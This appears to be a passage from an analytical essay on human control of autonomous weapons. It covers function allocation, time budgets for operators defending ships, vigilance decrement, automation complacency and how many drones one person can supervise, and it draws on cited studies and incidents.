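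The reviewers also found that existing methods poorly handle functions that several kinds of agent perform together. If a tube bursts in a reactor's steam generator, an automatic system should shut down the reactor and the operator isolates the damaged generator, while the natural circulation of water cools the core. Traditional methods treat people, software and such built-in safety features as separate categories. The reviewers would start, as MIL-STD-46855A does, without assuming who or what performs each function, and would also trace how mistakes in design or maintenance spread through the system. Weapons have such built-in features too. If a drone runs out of fuel after an hour, its search ends without anyone deciding to end it, and an analyst who divides the work only between operator and software may leave out that limit.

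Some advice in the literature transfers badly to weapons. The works that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed overwhelmingly favour a moderate level of automation, which the reviewers equate with levels 5 and 6. For a weapon, those levels differ in whether it attacks when the operator does not respond, so recommending both leaves the most important choice open. The literature also recommends dynamic allocation, in which tasks can move from an overloaded person to the machine. That may be sensible for routine adjustments in a control room, but if a weapon took over approvals whenever its operator had too many, human approval would disappear at the busiest moments, when mistakes may be most likely.

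### Three US weapon classes and the control of engagement

Listing functions can also show what a proposed rule would prohibit. In *Toward meaningful human control of autonomous weapons systems through function allocation*, Canellas and Haga (2015) listed the operator's functions and the weapon's functions for each of the three classes of weapon that the US Department of Defense defined in 2012. They then compared the lists with two definitions of meaningful human control.

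Article 36, a British campaign group, defined human control as requiring an operator to have "adequate contextual information" and to start each attack by "a positive action". The International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" and "active cognitive participation in the attack". Both want to ban fully autonomous weapons, but Canellas and Haga could not tell from the wording which kinds of human control the two groups agreed on.

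The lists showed more clearly that all three US classes would be illegal if either definition became law. Both definitions require a person to control the engagement of targets, but the US classes give that function to the weapon.

An autonomous weapon clearly fails to meet Article 36's definition, because it both selects and engages targets. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also fails. An operator can override it, but being able to stop an attack is different from taking a positive action to start one. More surprisingly, a semi-autonomous weapon fails too, because an operator selects the target but the weapon still engages it. A missile that homes in on an aircraft chosen by a pilot belongs to this class, and armed forces have used such missiles for decades without much controversy.

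The result depends partly on what "engagement" covers. If it includes the decision to fire, a pilot who launches a homing missile at a chosen aircraft seems to have taken a positive action to start the attack, and the missile might satisfy Article 36 after all. If it means only guiding the missile to its target, hardly any guided missile could satisfy Article 36. A more detailed list of steps would separate the decision to fire, the guidance and the decision to break off the attack, so that a treaty could specify which of them a person must control.

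Other parts of the definitions would remain hard to apply. Canellas and Haga warn that governments and manufacturers would have to decide for themselves what counts as "adequate" information or "sufficient" time to deliberate. They would be unlikely to agree, and a dishonest one could comply with the wording of the rule while giving the operator almost no control. The same lists of functions can help, because they require a designer to name the information and the step at which the operator receives it.

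### Authority, responsibility and blame

Canellas and Haga also use function allocation to examine who answers for an attack. In this literature, authority means the functions an agent is asked to perform, and responsibility means the outcomes for which others will hold it accountable. An agent can be responsible for an outcome that depends on functions another agent performs. Airline pilots, for example, remain responsible for the safety of a flight even while the autopilot makes many of the important adjustments. Canellas and Haga take from earlier work the principle that designers should consider responsibility for an outcome together with the authority to bring it about.

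If a ship's gun has the authority to fire and a human overseer has a veto, the navy may hold the overseer responsible when the gun shoots down a friendly aircraft. That may be fair if the overseer understood the situation and had enough time to stop the gun. But if the display showed only a symbol marked "hostile", the overseer could not check it independently and could only trust or distrust the system. Feigh and Pritchett observe that people tend to call such misplaced trust human error, even when the allocation made it likely.

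The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can settle on such a person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for a failure they could not control, which protects the technology and its designers. The collision of the USS John S. McCain is close to an example, since the Navy's investigators blamed the crew for errors that the design of the steering system had made more likely. The crew were not powerless, though, and better training might have enabled them to recover control.

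Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, apply the idea to the armed forces. They want people to make all the moral decisions in a team, meaning those that affect human values such as life, safety and privacy. They add that giving someone such a decision without enough time or information creates a moral crumple zone. Their example is a self-driving car that unexpectedly hands control to its driver in a difficult traffic situation, leaving the driver with nominal authority for the last few seconds but no real control.

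It is not always obvious when a machine has taken over a moral decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues think a guided torpedo only carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. They are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship, or an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. "Threat" leaves more to interpretation than a recorded sound does. Holding only the person who switched on the vessel responsible would be odd, since much of the authority lies with whoever wrote the rule for recognising threats.

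A designer can close the gap by giving the overseer better information and more time, or by placing responsibility on the people who set the gun's rules. The law can hinder the second option. Cummings wrote in 2019 that the United States indemnified arms manufacturers against battlefield accidents, and argued that it should stop, especially for autonomous weapons. Indemnity makes blame more likely to fall on someone in uniform. Schraagen makes a related objection to defining autonomous weapons only by what happens after activation, because this leaves out the long series of decisions that led to the attack. Schraagen compares this to blaming a nurse for a medication error that arose from how the hospital organised its work, a problem that any replacement would also face.

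### Uncertainty about the target

Cummings's more direct rule for designers is that the human role should grow with the uncertainty of the task. The 2014 article builds on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between behaviour based on skills, rules and knowledge. Keeping an aircraft level is a skill, and automation generally does it better than people. Responding to an engine warning means finding and following the right rule, which a computer can also do if its sensors correctly report what is wrong. Knowledge matters when no rule quite fits, as in 2009, when the captain of a US Airways jet that had lost both engines chose to land on the Hudson River. Even then, the aircraft's computers helped hold it at the right angle and speed. Cummings adds a fourth category, expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge in a wide range of uncertain conditions.

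In this scheme, a task is a good candidate for automation if uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Cummings, Technology and Society, 2019) applies this to targets. Bridges and buildings don't move, and planners can study them for days or weeks. A Tomahawk cruise missile, which matches the terrain to a digital map, can fly more than 1,000 miles and hit such a target more accurately than a pilot can. Cummings thinks human control over such an attack is probably most meaningful when a senior official gives final approval to the target. A bomber pilot is busy reaching the release point and watching for enemy missiles, so a last check from the cockpit may add little.

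Moving targets that appear at short notice are far more uncertain. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq when their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. They shot both down, killing all 26 people on board. One controller on an American radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller speaking to the fighters from the same aircraft did not know this. One investigation found 130 human errors. Cummings nevertheless argued that people should keep identifying such targets, because the machines of 2019 would have been worse at it.

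The rule therefore compares people with machines, much as the Fitts list does, but the result depends on the target. It gives people tasks at which they, like machines, often fail. Cummings accepts this, and says that if machines proved better than people at identifying moving targets, armed forces would be obliged to use them.

The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of uncertainty. Cummings treats the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a case that should have involved little uncertainty, since the target was a building and the planners had time to study it. The location was certain, but the reviewers did not realise that the building's identity was uncertain. A designer who classified the mission by whether the target could move would have put it in the safe category.

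In a December 2019 article, Cummings called computer vision based on machine learning "deeply flawed" and showed an algorithm misidentifying a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in unusual poses, such as lying on their sides. She did not expect machines that relied on such vision to outperform people at finding moving targets in the near future. She also said driverless cars were unreliable at identifying objects. Driverless taxis have since gone into regular service in several American cities, so her assessment can't be relied on to describe machine vision today.

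Armed forces have not waited for the question to be settled either. Schraagen cites a 2023 New Scientist report that Ukraine was using drones that could identify and attack military objects by themselves. This shows that an army at war was willing to hand over the step that Cummings had reserved for people, but not how often the drones identified targets correctly. The success of self-driving taxis is also indirect evidence, because they drive on streets that engineers have mapped, and other drivers do not try to deceive them. Schraagen, drawing on another contributor to the same book, argues that AI depends on plentiful data and stable judgements, which war tends to destroy.

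To apply the rule now, a designer would need trials that compare a particular weapon with trained operators on the same targets, in the same weather and with the same camouflage. Cummings would make this comparison part of certifying a weapon before use. If the machine made fewer mistakes than the operators in open desert but more at the edge of a village, the human role under the rule would differ between the two places, even for the same weapon.

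## How much time a person has to decide

An operator who recognises targets better than any machine is no help if the missile hits the ship before they decide. So before assigning a step to a person, an analyst has to work out how many seconds the person will have for it. This time budget is the time available minus the time the machine needs for its own steps.

For a ship under attack, the available time begins when the radar detects the missile and ends when the missile is too close for the ship's weapons to stop it. The missile crosses the distance between those two points at its closing speed, the speed at which the gap to the ship shrinks. This gives a simple formula:

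time budget = (detection range − minimum engagement range) ÷ closing speed − time for the machine's steps

### A missile skimming the sea

Suppose that a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. These heights, and the ranges, speeds and machine times below, are assumptions. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is within a distance d of the ship:

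d = 4.12 × (√h1 + √h2)

Here d is in kilometres, and h1 and h2 are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The factor 4.12 accounts for the air bending radar beams slightly downwards. The radar's horizon is about 18.4 km away, and the radar can first detect the missile when it is about 9.2 km beyond that horizon, at a total distance of about 27.6 km.

Suppose also that the ship's interceptors cannot hit anything closer than 2 km, and that the machine's steps take 15 seconds, including forming a track, working out where to aim, launching an interceptor and flying it to the missile. A missile at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, takes 85 seconds to cross the remaining 25.6 km, which leaves a person about 70 seconds to decide. A missile at 900 metres a second takes 28 seconds, which leaves about 13. Tripling the speed cuts the person's time by about four fifths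 because the machine's steps still take 15 seconds.

| Situation | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects one missile at 27.6 km | 70 s | 13 s |
| Radar detects one missile only at 15 km | 28 s | None |
| Four missiles arrive together and one person judges each in turn | 18 s each | 3 s each |
| An aircraft above the ship, at 1,000 m, detects one missile at about 139 km | 443 s | 138 s |

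A ship could realistically detect a missile late. Montgomery's *Trust in the Machine* (2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, explains that turbulent air and clutter from a nearby coast can make a ship's radar miss real objects or show false ones. If the radar picks up the fast missile only at 15 km, the machine alone needs slightly more time than is left.

With four missiles, the person could save time by making one decision for the whole group, but that would also mean firing on any aircraft that the software had wrongly included. Mixed attacks are harder to sort but may allow more time for some targets. On 9 January 2024, US ships and aircraft in the Red Sea shot down 18 drones, two cruise missiles and a ballistic missile that Yemen's Houthi movement had launched, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The US Navy is in its longest sea battle* (2024). A drone flying at 50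 metres a second, at the same height as the missile in the example, would leave more than eight minutes.

Officers who fought in the Red Sea describe time limits close to the fast missile's 13 seconds. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS that a missile took about 75 seconds from launch to impact, and that a destroyer's captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot it down, according to The Palestine Chronicle. The captain therefore had at most a fifth of the flight time to decide. Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer Carney said that dealing with an anti-ship ballistic missile took nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish" (Nieberg, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, 2024). These figures are remarks to reporters, not measurements. Ballistic missiles arc high above the horizon, so the formula for d does not apply to them.

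### Reacting and judging

Reaction time is only a small part of the time a person needs to decide. Cummings writes in Technology and Society that even someone paying perfect attention takes about half a second to see a problem and act. That is roughly the time it takes to press a button when a light comes on. Deciding whether the light stands for a missile or an airliner takes longer, and how much longer depends on what the person has to find out.

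On the Carney, the crew had to work out whether the missile was heading towards them and whether their weapons could reach it, then make sure that nobody was on deck where the launch might hurt them. Crews also choose which weapon to use. According to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, the Navy's Standard missiles can cost as much as $4 million each, and crews sometimes fire them at drones that may cost $10,000. Robertson did not mention having to check that the target wasn't a civilian aircraft. Its speed may have ruled that out already, since no airliner flies at 900 metres a second. An object flying at 250 metres a second gives the crew more time, but it could be an airliner.

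People can react to an emergency long before they understand it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre recounts that the automatic safety systems and the operators had all responded within 13 seconds in the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. But the operators took eight minutes to discover that someone had left a cooling valve closed, and more than two hours to discover that another valve had stuck open. They reacted quickly enough, but because one indicator light had failed and a repair tag hid another, nobody could have worked out the cause from the panel in 13 seconds.

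Scharre uses "slack" to mean the time between events in which people can notice a failure, think and change course. In a weapon system with little slack, a small error may lead to an attack while the overseer is still trying to understand it. Time pressure also makes people in combat prone to biases, so they fail to weigh all the relevant information, according to research cited by Cummings. A crew may therefore decide worse with 13 seconds than with 70, even if they can finish the necessary checks in 13.

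### Approval, veto or a decision in advance

An approval role is workable if the person can notice the request, judge it and answer in the time available, even in the hardest case the weapon is meant to handle. Seventy seconds should be enough for a trained crew to make checks like the Carney's and perhaps to call an unknown aircraft by radio. Thirteen seconds might be enough if the crew expects an attack and has little left to check. Three seconds for each of four missiles is enough to press a button for each one, but leaves hardly any time for judgment.

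Requiring human approval can fail even when the operator has time to decide. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed its crew. According to CNAS, the battery needed human approval for each engagement, and the operator accepted the system's mistaken identification of the Tornado as a missile. Montgomery instead describes the Patriots in that war as operating under a human veto. If CNAS is right, requiring approval rather than relying on a veto did not save the crew.

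An overseer with a veto needs as long to decide as an approver, because both have to make the same judgement. Switching to a veto therefore doesn't help a designer who has too little time for approval. The overseer may even have less time, because if the weapon fires as soon as it is ready, the overseer has only the few seconds it spends calculating. The designer could make the weapon wait until the last moment it can still stop the missile. That would give the overseer all the available time, but the ship would lose its chance of a second shot if the first one missed.

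On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook two American fighters for anti-ship missiles. It fired one missile at each within about a minute, hitting the first aircraft and missing the second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Word of possible friendly fire spread through the carrier's strike group over the next few minutes, but nobody gave an order, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A veto from outside the ship could have prevented the second shot only if it had arrived within about a minute of the first. Lack of time was only part of the problem, since investigators found that the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it, according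 to Task & Purpose.

For some weapons, no person can take part once an attack has begun. Canellas and Haga mention a German example in Technology and Society, the Active Vehicle Protection System, which defends a vehicle by launching fragmentation grenades at incoming missiles and reacts in less than 400 milliseconds. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away and flying at 250 metres a second would hit after 400 milliseconds, before even a perfectly attentive gunner could press a button.

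The crew of such a vehicle can only decide beforehand whether to switch the system on, based on what they know about where they are going and who will be near the vehicle. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wants operators to have "a means for the rapid suspension of attacks". An off switch would let the crew prevent the next launch but not stop one that has started. Anyone who applied the committee's demand to weapons in general would have to exempt vehicle protection systems or give them up.

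### How Phalanx and Aegis move the decision earlier

The Phalanx gun is the last defence for many warships. Kunstmann (2025), in the US Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes such weapons as built to respond automatically, faster than a human can react. In automatic mode, Phalanx fires by itself, though an operator can override it. But it also has a manual mode, in which it identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires the gun.

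Suppose Phalanx starts responding to a missile at 5 km, has to destroy it before it comes within 500 metres, and needs four seconds for its own steps. The operator then has 11 seconds to decide if the missile travels at 300 metres a second, but only one second if it travels at 900 metres a second. Manual mode might work against the slower missile, but for the faster one the crew must have chosen automatic mode before it appears, perhaps when intelligence warns of an attack or when the last friendly helicopter has landed.

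In January 2024 the destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile of the ship, as Ziezulewicz reported in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about six seconds. The official who confirmed the incident would not explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not destroyed the missile earlier, so it is unclear whether the crew had run short of time.

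Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects radar, computers and missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), its designers intended it to cover everything "from detection to kill", and it can track more than 100 objects. A captain could not judge that many objects one by one in a few seconds.

Montgomery, a US Navy commander, describes how crews using Aegis make part of their judgement in advance. Before a deployment, the crew collects the characteristics of likely threats in the region and writes if-then rules called "doctrine statements", which it should update when the ship enters a different region. A rule can refer to an object's range, height, speed and course, whether it is approaching, and how it answers an electronic request to identify itself as a friend. Aegis uses these characteristics to classify the objects its radar detects.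 If an object looks hostile, Aegis can choose a weapon and launch it without human intervention.

The US Navy usually stops the process just before the launch so that the captain can approve it. Crews write this pause into the doctrine statements, and a switch with a physical key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, can disable the missile launchers. If there is no pause, the crew can still veto the launch, but rules they wrote earlier largely determine what to attack. Another American system, the Ship Self-Defense System, has a similar range of settings. A Navy training manual, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, explains that the system can recommend when to engage or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons itself.

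Moving a decision earlier gives people more time but less information. An officer who writes a rule in port can spend a day on it and ask a lawyer, but has to guess what will be in the air when Aegis applies it. The officer at the console sees the actual track but has only seconds to decide. Montgomery also heard from people who had operated Aegis that crews did not trust it to run with only a human veto, partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements would interact. Such interviews cannot establish how common this distrust is. But if the people who write the rules cannot predict their combined effect, the extra time gives them little control.

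### Operators far from the weapon

If a person controls a weapon by radio, the analyst also subtracts the time the picture takes to reach the operator and the response takes to travel back from the time available to decide. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km high, and back down. The picture and the response together therefore take about half a second, not counting video processing. This is as long as the operator's own reaction time. A lorry driving at 20 metres a second moves about 20 metres during the signal delay and reaction time combined.

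The same formula works for calling off an attack, with different distances. Suppose an operator watching through a missile's camera can first tell an ambulance from an army lorry at 3 km, and the missile can no longer steer to a safe spot once it is within 1 km. At 250 metres a second, the missile covers the 2 km in between in eight seconds. Reaction time and link delay take up one second, leaving seven for the judgement. Cummings acknowledges that such cameras give a pilot a small window to turn a weapon away, but doubts that people can use it well under that pressure. A better camera or a slower missile would allow more time.

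If an enemy jams the link, a remote operator has no time to decide, however slowly the target moves. According to CNAS, a possible advantage of autonomous weapons is that uncrewed craft could still defend themselves or attack targets that appear when the link is down. These two uses need different arguments, because a craft under fire may have seconds to act, whereas one that finds a target can often leave it alone. A drone that loses contact must be able to fly safely by itself, but it does not follow that it must also be able to attack by itself. The US Air Force's Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, lands at an emergency airfield when it loses contact.

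### The argument from speed

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that war has become too fast for human approval. Montgomery illustrates this with a fictional attack in the South China Sea, in which an American destroyer sails within 12 nautical miles of a Chinese base on Fiery Cross Reef with Aegis set to wait for the operator's permission. Anti-ship missiles approach at three times the speed of sound. The alarm sounds less than five seconds before impact, and the destroyer's own missiles have only begun to climb when the ship is hit. Montgomery concludes that policymakers who insist on human judgement rely on outdated assumptions about how much time there is. People also make mistakes under such pressure, as the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes did when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

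The arithmetic is plausible. If the missiles came from the reef and the ship was 12 nautical miles (22 km) away, a person would have about five seconds to decide under the worked example's assumptions. But the time is that short partly because someone ordered the ship to sail so close, and that person could have decided beforehand how to set Aegis for the passage. Montgomery also explains that the Navy prefers to wait in such waters because a missile fired by accident could start a fight with China. A faster setting would reduce the risk of losing the ship to a surprise attack but increase the risk of starting a war by mistake, and we can't determine which is worse by calculating the seconds available.

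Dan Saxon's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), takes the opposite view, that designers should slow autonomous weapons until people can apply reasoning and law while the weapons operate. Saxon argues that developers concentrate on making weapons faster and more overwhelming and do not try to create opportunities for human reasoning. Large, fast swarms would make such reasoning nearly impossible and leave people, at best, as "programmers of the law".

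That is good advice for a weapon whose users decide when to attack. The designer of a swarm can limit how many drones may send approval requests in a minute, or have them circle until someone answers. It is poor advice for a gun that defends a ship, because slowing the gun does not delay the incoming missile. Saxon recognises that the race has a military logic, since no armed force wants to fall behind. The race also makes part of the argument from speed true, because each side's faster missiles leave the other side less time to decide.

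A defender can also gain time. In the table, an aircraft at 1,000 metres raises the time to decide about the fast missile from 13 to 138 seconds. The ship may not be able to hit the missile at 139 km, but its crew can start identifying it. Osborn reports in *Ocean Warrior Defenses* that fighters from an American carrier helped ships see and track incoming missiles and drones in the Red Sea in 2024. Engineers could also shorten the machine's 15 seconds, but neither measure helps much against a rocket fired from across the street.

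ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, lists Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Harpy-type drones together as weapons that can attack autonomously under defined conditions. Lack of time does not justify that autonomy equally for all of them. Phalanx operators always have only seconds to decide, as do operators of vehicle protection systems and of guns like C-RAM that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. Aegis and Patriot operators have only seconds against some missiles but may have minutes against a slow drone or a distant aircraft.

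Harpy can search for hours but may have little time to attack once it finds a radar, because the enemy can switch the radar off. A rocket launcher in a valley may likewise drive away or fire. If Harpy waits for approval and the radar goes silent, its users usually lose only an opportunity, and they may get another. If the radar is guiding a missile towards one of their own aircraft, the deadline is as real as a ship's, and the analyst should calculate the time budget for that case separately.

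## How long and how widely a person can pay attention

An overseer may have enough time to stop a mistaken attack and still miss it because their attention was elsewhere when it began. The term "attention span" covers three limits. People get worse at spotting a rare event the longer they watch for it, they can keep track of only so many systems at once, and they need time to get back into a task after a quiet spell. An analyst has to check a human role against all three, since easing one can make another worse. Giving a bored overseer ten drones to watch instead of one may relieve the boredom, but it leaves nine drones unwatched at any moment.

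### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British airmen hunted German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens on long flights. They were well trained and keen to succeed, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task. People watched a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps, and reported the occasional double step. In two-hour sessions, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more gradually after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind.

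Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have confirmed it. The fall is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks it can start within the first few minutes. Hourly watch changes therefore come too late to prevent most of the loss, though they do give a tired person a rest.

A watcher who misses more signals has not necessarily become worse at seeing them. Researchers separate the ability to tell signals from everything else, written d′, from the willingness to report one:

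d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real signals that the watcher reports, and F is the share of other events that the watcher reports by mistake. The function z turns each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Suppose an overseer starts a shift by catching 90 per cent of a weapon's mistaken targets and objecting to 10 per cent of its correct ones. An hour later the overseer catches 80 per cent of the mistaken targets and objects to only 4 per cent of the correct ones. In both cases d′ is about 2.6. The overseer is still just as able to tell correct targets from mistaken ones, but has become more reluctant to object, so twice as many mistaken attacks go ahead.

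Many studies have found this kind of shift, perhaps because watchers learn how rare the signals are. A real loss of sensitivity seems to occur only in very demanding tasks, such as those where signals are faint, events follow each other quickly or the watcher must compare each one with something held in memory. An analyst would want to know which is happening, because a reluctant overseer might improve with practice on a realistic number of mistakes, while one who can no longer see the difference needs a rest or a better picture.

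The evidence suggests that watching is hard work, though researchers used to regard it as dull but easy. In one three-hour experiment, levels of the stress hormones adrenaline and noradrenaline rose in people who were only watching for a light to brighten, as they did in people busy with buttons, levers and pedals. In another experiment, people reported 120 per cent more fatigue after 40 minutes of watching. People also rate the mental workload of such tasks above that of mental arithmetic, mainly because of the concentration and frustration involved. Lack of sleep makes people miss more signals. On a simulated radar, detections dropped from 100 to 70 per cent as time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours.

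Most of these experiments used simple signals in a laboratory, so their percentages do not apply directly to operating a weapon. In a more realistic study, US soldiers on simulated sentry duty stood in a foxhole for three hours and fired a rifle simulator when silhouettes of enemy troops popped up. They took longer to detect the targets as time went on, and their mood changed from vigour to fatigue. The researchers advised limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

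### Trusting a machine that seldom fails

A person who oversees a reliable machine is watching for mistakes that may be very rare. Suppose that software mislabels one target in 10,000, and that an operator checks one target a minute for eight hours a day. The operator will see a mistake about once every three weeks, and all the checks in between will make checking seem unnecessary.

Researchers call the resulting neglect complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It can affect experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. An operator who attends to the work that needs doing and leaves the reliable machine alone is usually behaving sensibly, although the term "complacency" suggests laziness.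 Operators may also accept the machine's answer without checking it independently, a tendency called automation bias.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This seems to be the crash Gariepy cited when arguing that a person can't monitor a machine for hours. But the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

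The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system to wait one second at that point before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over. After that second, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. The car therefore depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone.

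The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. This time the operator looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking in time to avoid her.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but called such distraction a typical effect of complacency. It also blamed Uber for doing too little to counter that complacency. About five months earlier, the company had gone from two operators in each car to one, who had to watch the road and record events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB concluded from research in several fields that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures,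 and worse when failures are rare.

Uber needed an attentive operator on every trip, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if operators were inattentive on only one trip in a hundred, about 500 trips would have had no attentive operator. The operator in the crash was watching television against company rules, so the crash does not show that a conscientious operator would have missed the woman. Military discipline may keep phones out of a control room, but people can stop paying attention without a phone.

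### How many systems one person can direct

If several systems share one person, an analyst can estimate how many is too many. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. The number of robots that one person can handle is called the fan-out:

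fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can operate alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of its operator's attention. During those 60 seconds, the operator can attend to four other drones for 15 seconds each, so the fan-out is five. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to only two others in that time, and the fan-out is three.

In both cases the operator is always busy. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Keeping the operator below that limit reduces the number of drones one person can control from five to three in one case, and from three to two in the other.

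Drones also have to wait. Two may need help at once, so that one has to queue, or the operator may not notice that a drone needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example with 15-second checks, an average wait of 15 seconds reduces the fan-out from five to three. In the example with 30-second checks, a wait of 30 seconds reduces it from three to two.

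To measure such waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, direct four simulated drones on missions to destroy enemy air defences. Each person used one of four kinds of computer support in two 30-minute sessions, one easier and one harder. The participants changed routes when plans went wrong and, with most kinds of support, gave the commands to arm and fire. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out in the harder sessions by 36 to 67 per cent.

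Most of the waiting, 63 per cent in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones, occurred because people had not noticed a problem. They forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threatened area. A computer that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes made matters worse, because people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. In another version, the computer armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds, but the predicted fan-out still fell by 36 per cent. These percentages are rough because only three people used each kind of support, but they are a reason not to assume that a veto role takes almost no attention.

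Recent work also finds the simple formula too generous. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found the model they propose in *Fan-Out Revisited* more accurate than earlier ones. A dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), explains that neglect time mixes up what a robot can do with how its operator behaves. For example, a drone might be able to operate alone for only one minute, but its operator might leave it for three.

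*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports the opposite result. In its mathematical analysis and simulations, one person could always manage a team at least as large as the fan-out. One of the simulated tasks was surveying an area, where a robot that has to wait just covers less ground. A drone waiting for permission to attack may lose its target, while one that attacks unless a person vetoes it doesn't wait at all.

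### One commander and a hundred robots

Under US civil rules, a person still needs a waiver to control more than one small drone at a time, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for managing groups of aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has tried to go much further in its OFFSET programme, in which teams deployed swarms of small flying and ground robots in mock towns on military training sites.

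Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. In November 2021, at Fort Campbell, two trained commanders took turns directing a swarm of real and simulated vehicles. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. An algorithm estimated the commander's overall workload by combining a modelled figure for visual load with estimates of mental effort, speech, listening and physical effort from body-worn sensors. Of 12,181 usable estimates of overall workload over twelve shifts, 3.2 per cent indicated overload. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* adds that the overload occurred often but lasted only a few minutes at a time, and that the commanders completed their missions.

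One person can direct so many robots by commanding them in groups. Adams, like Kendall, compares the job to calling plays in American football. The commander might order a group to examine the outside of a building. Software then picks suitable robots nearby, plans their routes and replaces any whose batteries run low. The team had also prepared and rehearsed much of each mission in simulation. In the formula's terms, the robots had a long neglect time, and one interaction served many of them.

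The number of people needed also depends on which roles are counted. Another OFFSET team, in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the human work into five roles, including a commander who did not directly command the swarm, an operator who did, and an engineer who looked after the robots' condition. An army that relied only on the headline figure of one person for a hundred robots could badly underestimate the staff it needs.

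The figure of a hundred does not carry over to other tasks either. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents another tabletop display for directing drones, notes that larger fleets can raise workload and reduce the operator's awareness of the situation, and that many existing screens split the necessary information between separate maps and camera views. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to define one manageable size for all swarms, because the limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

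### After a quiet spell

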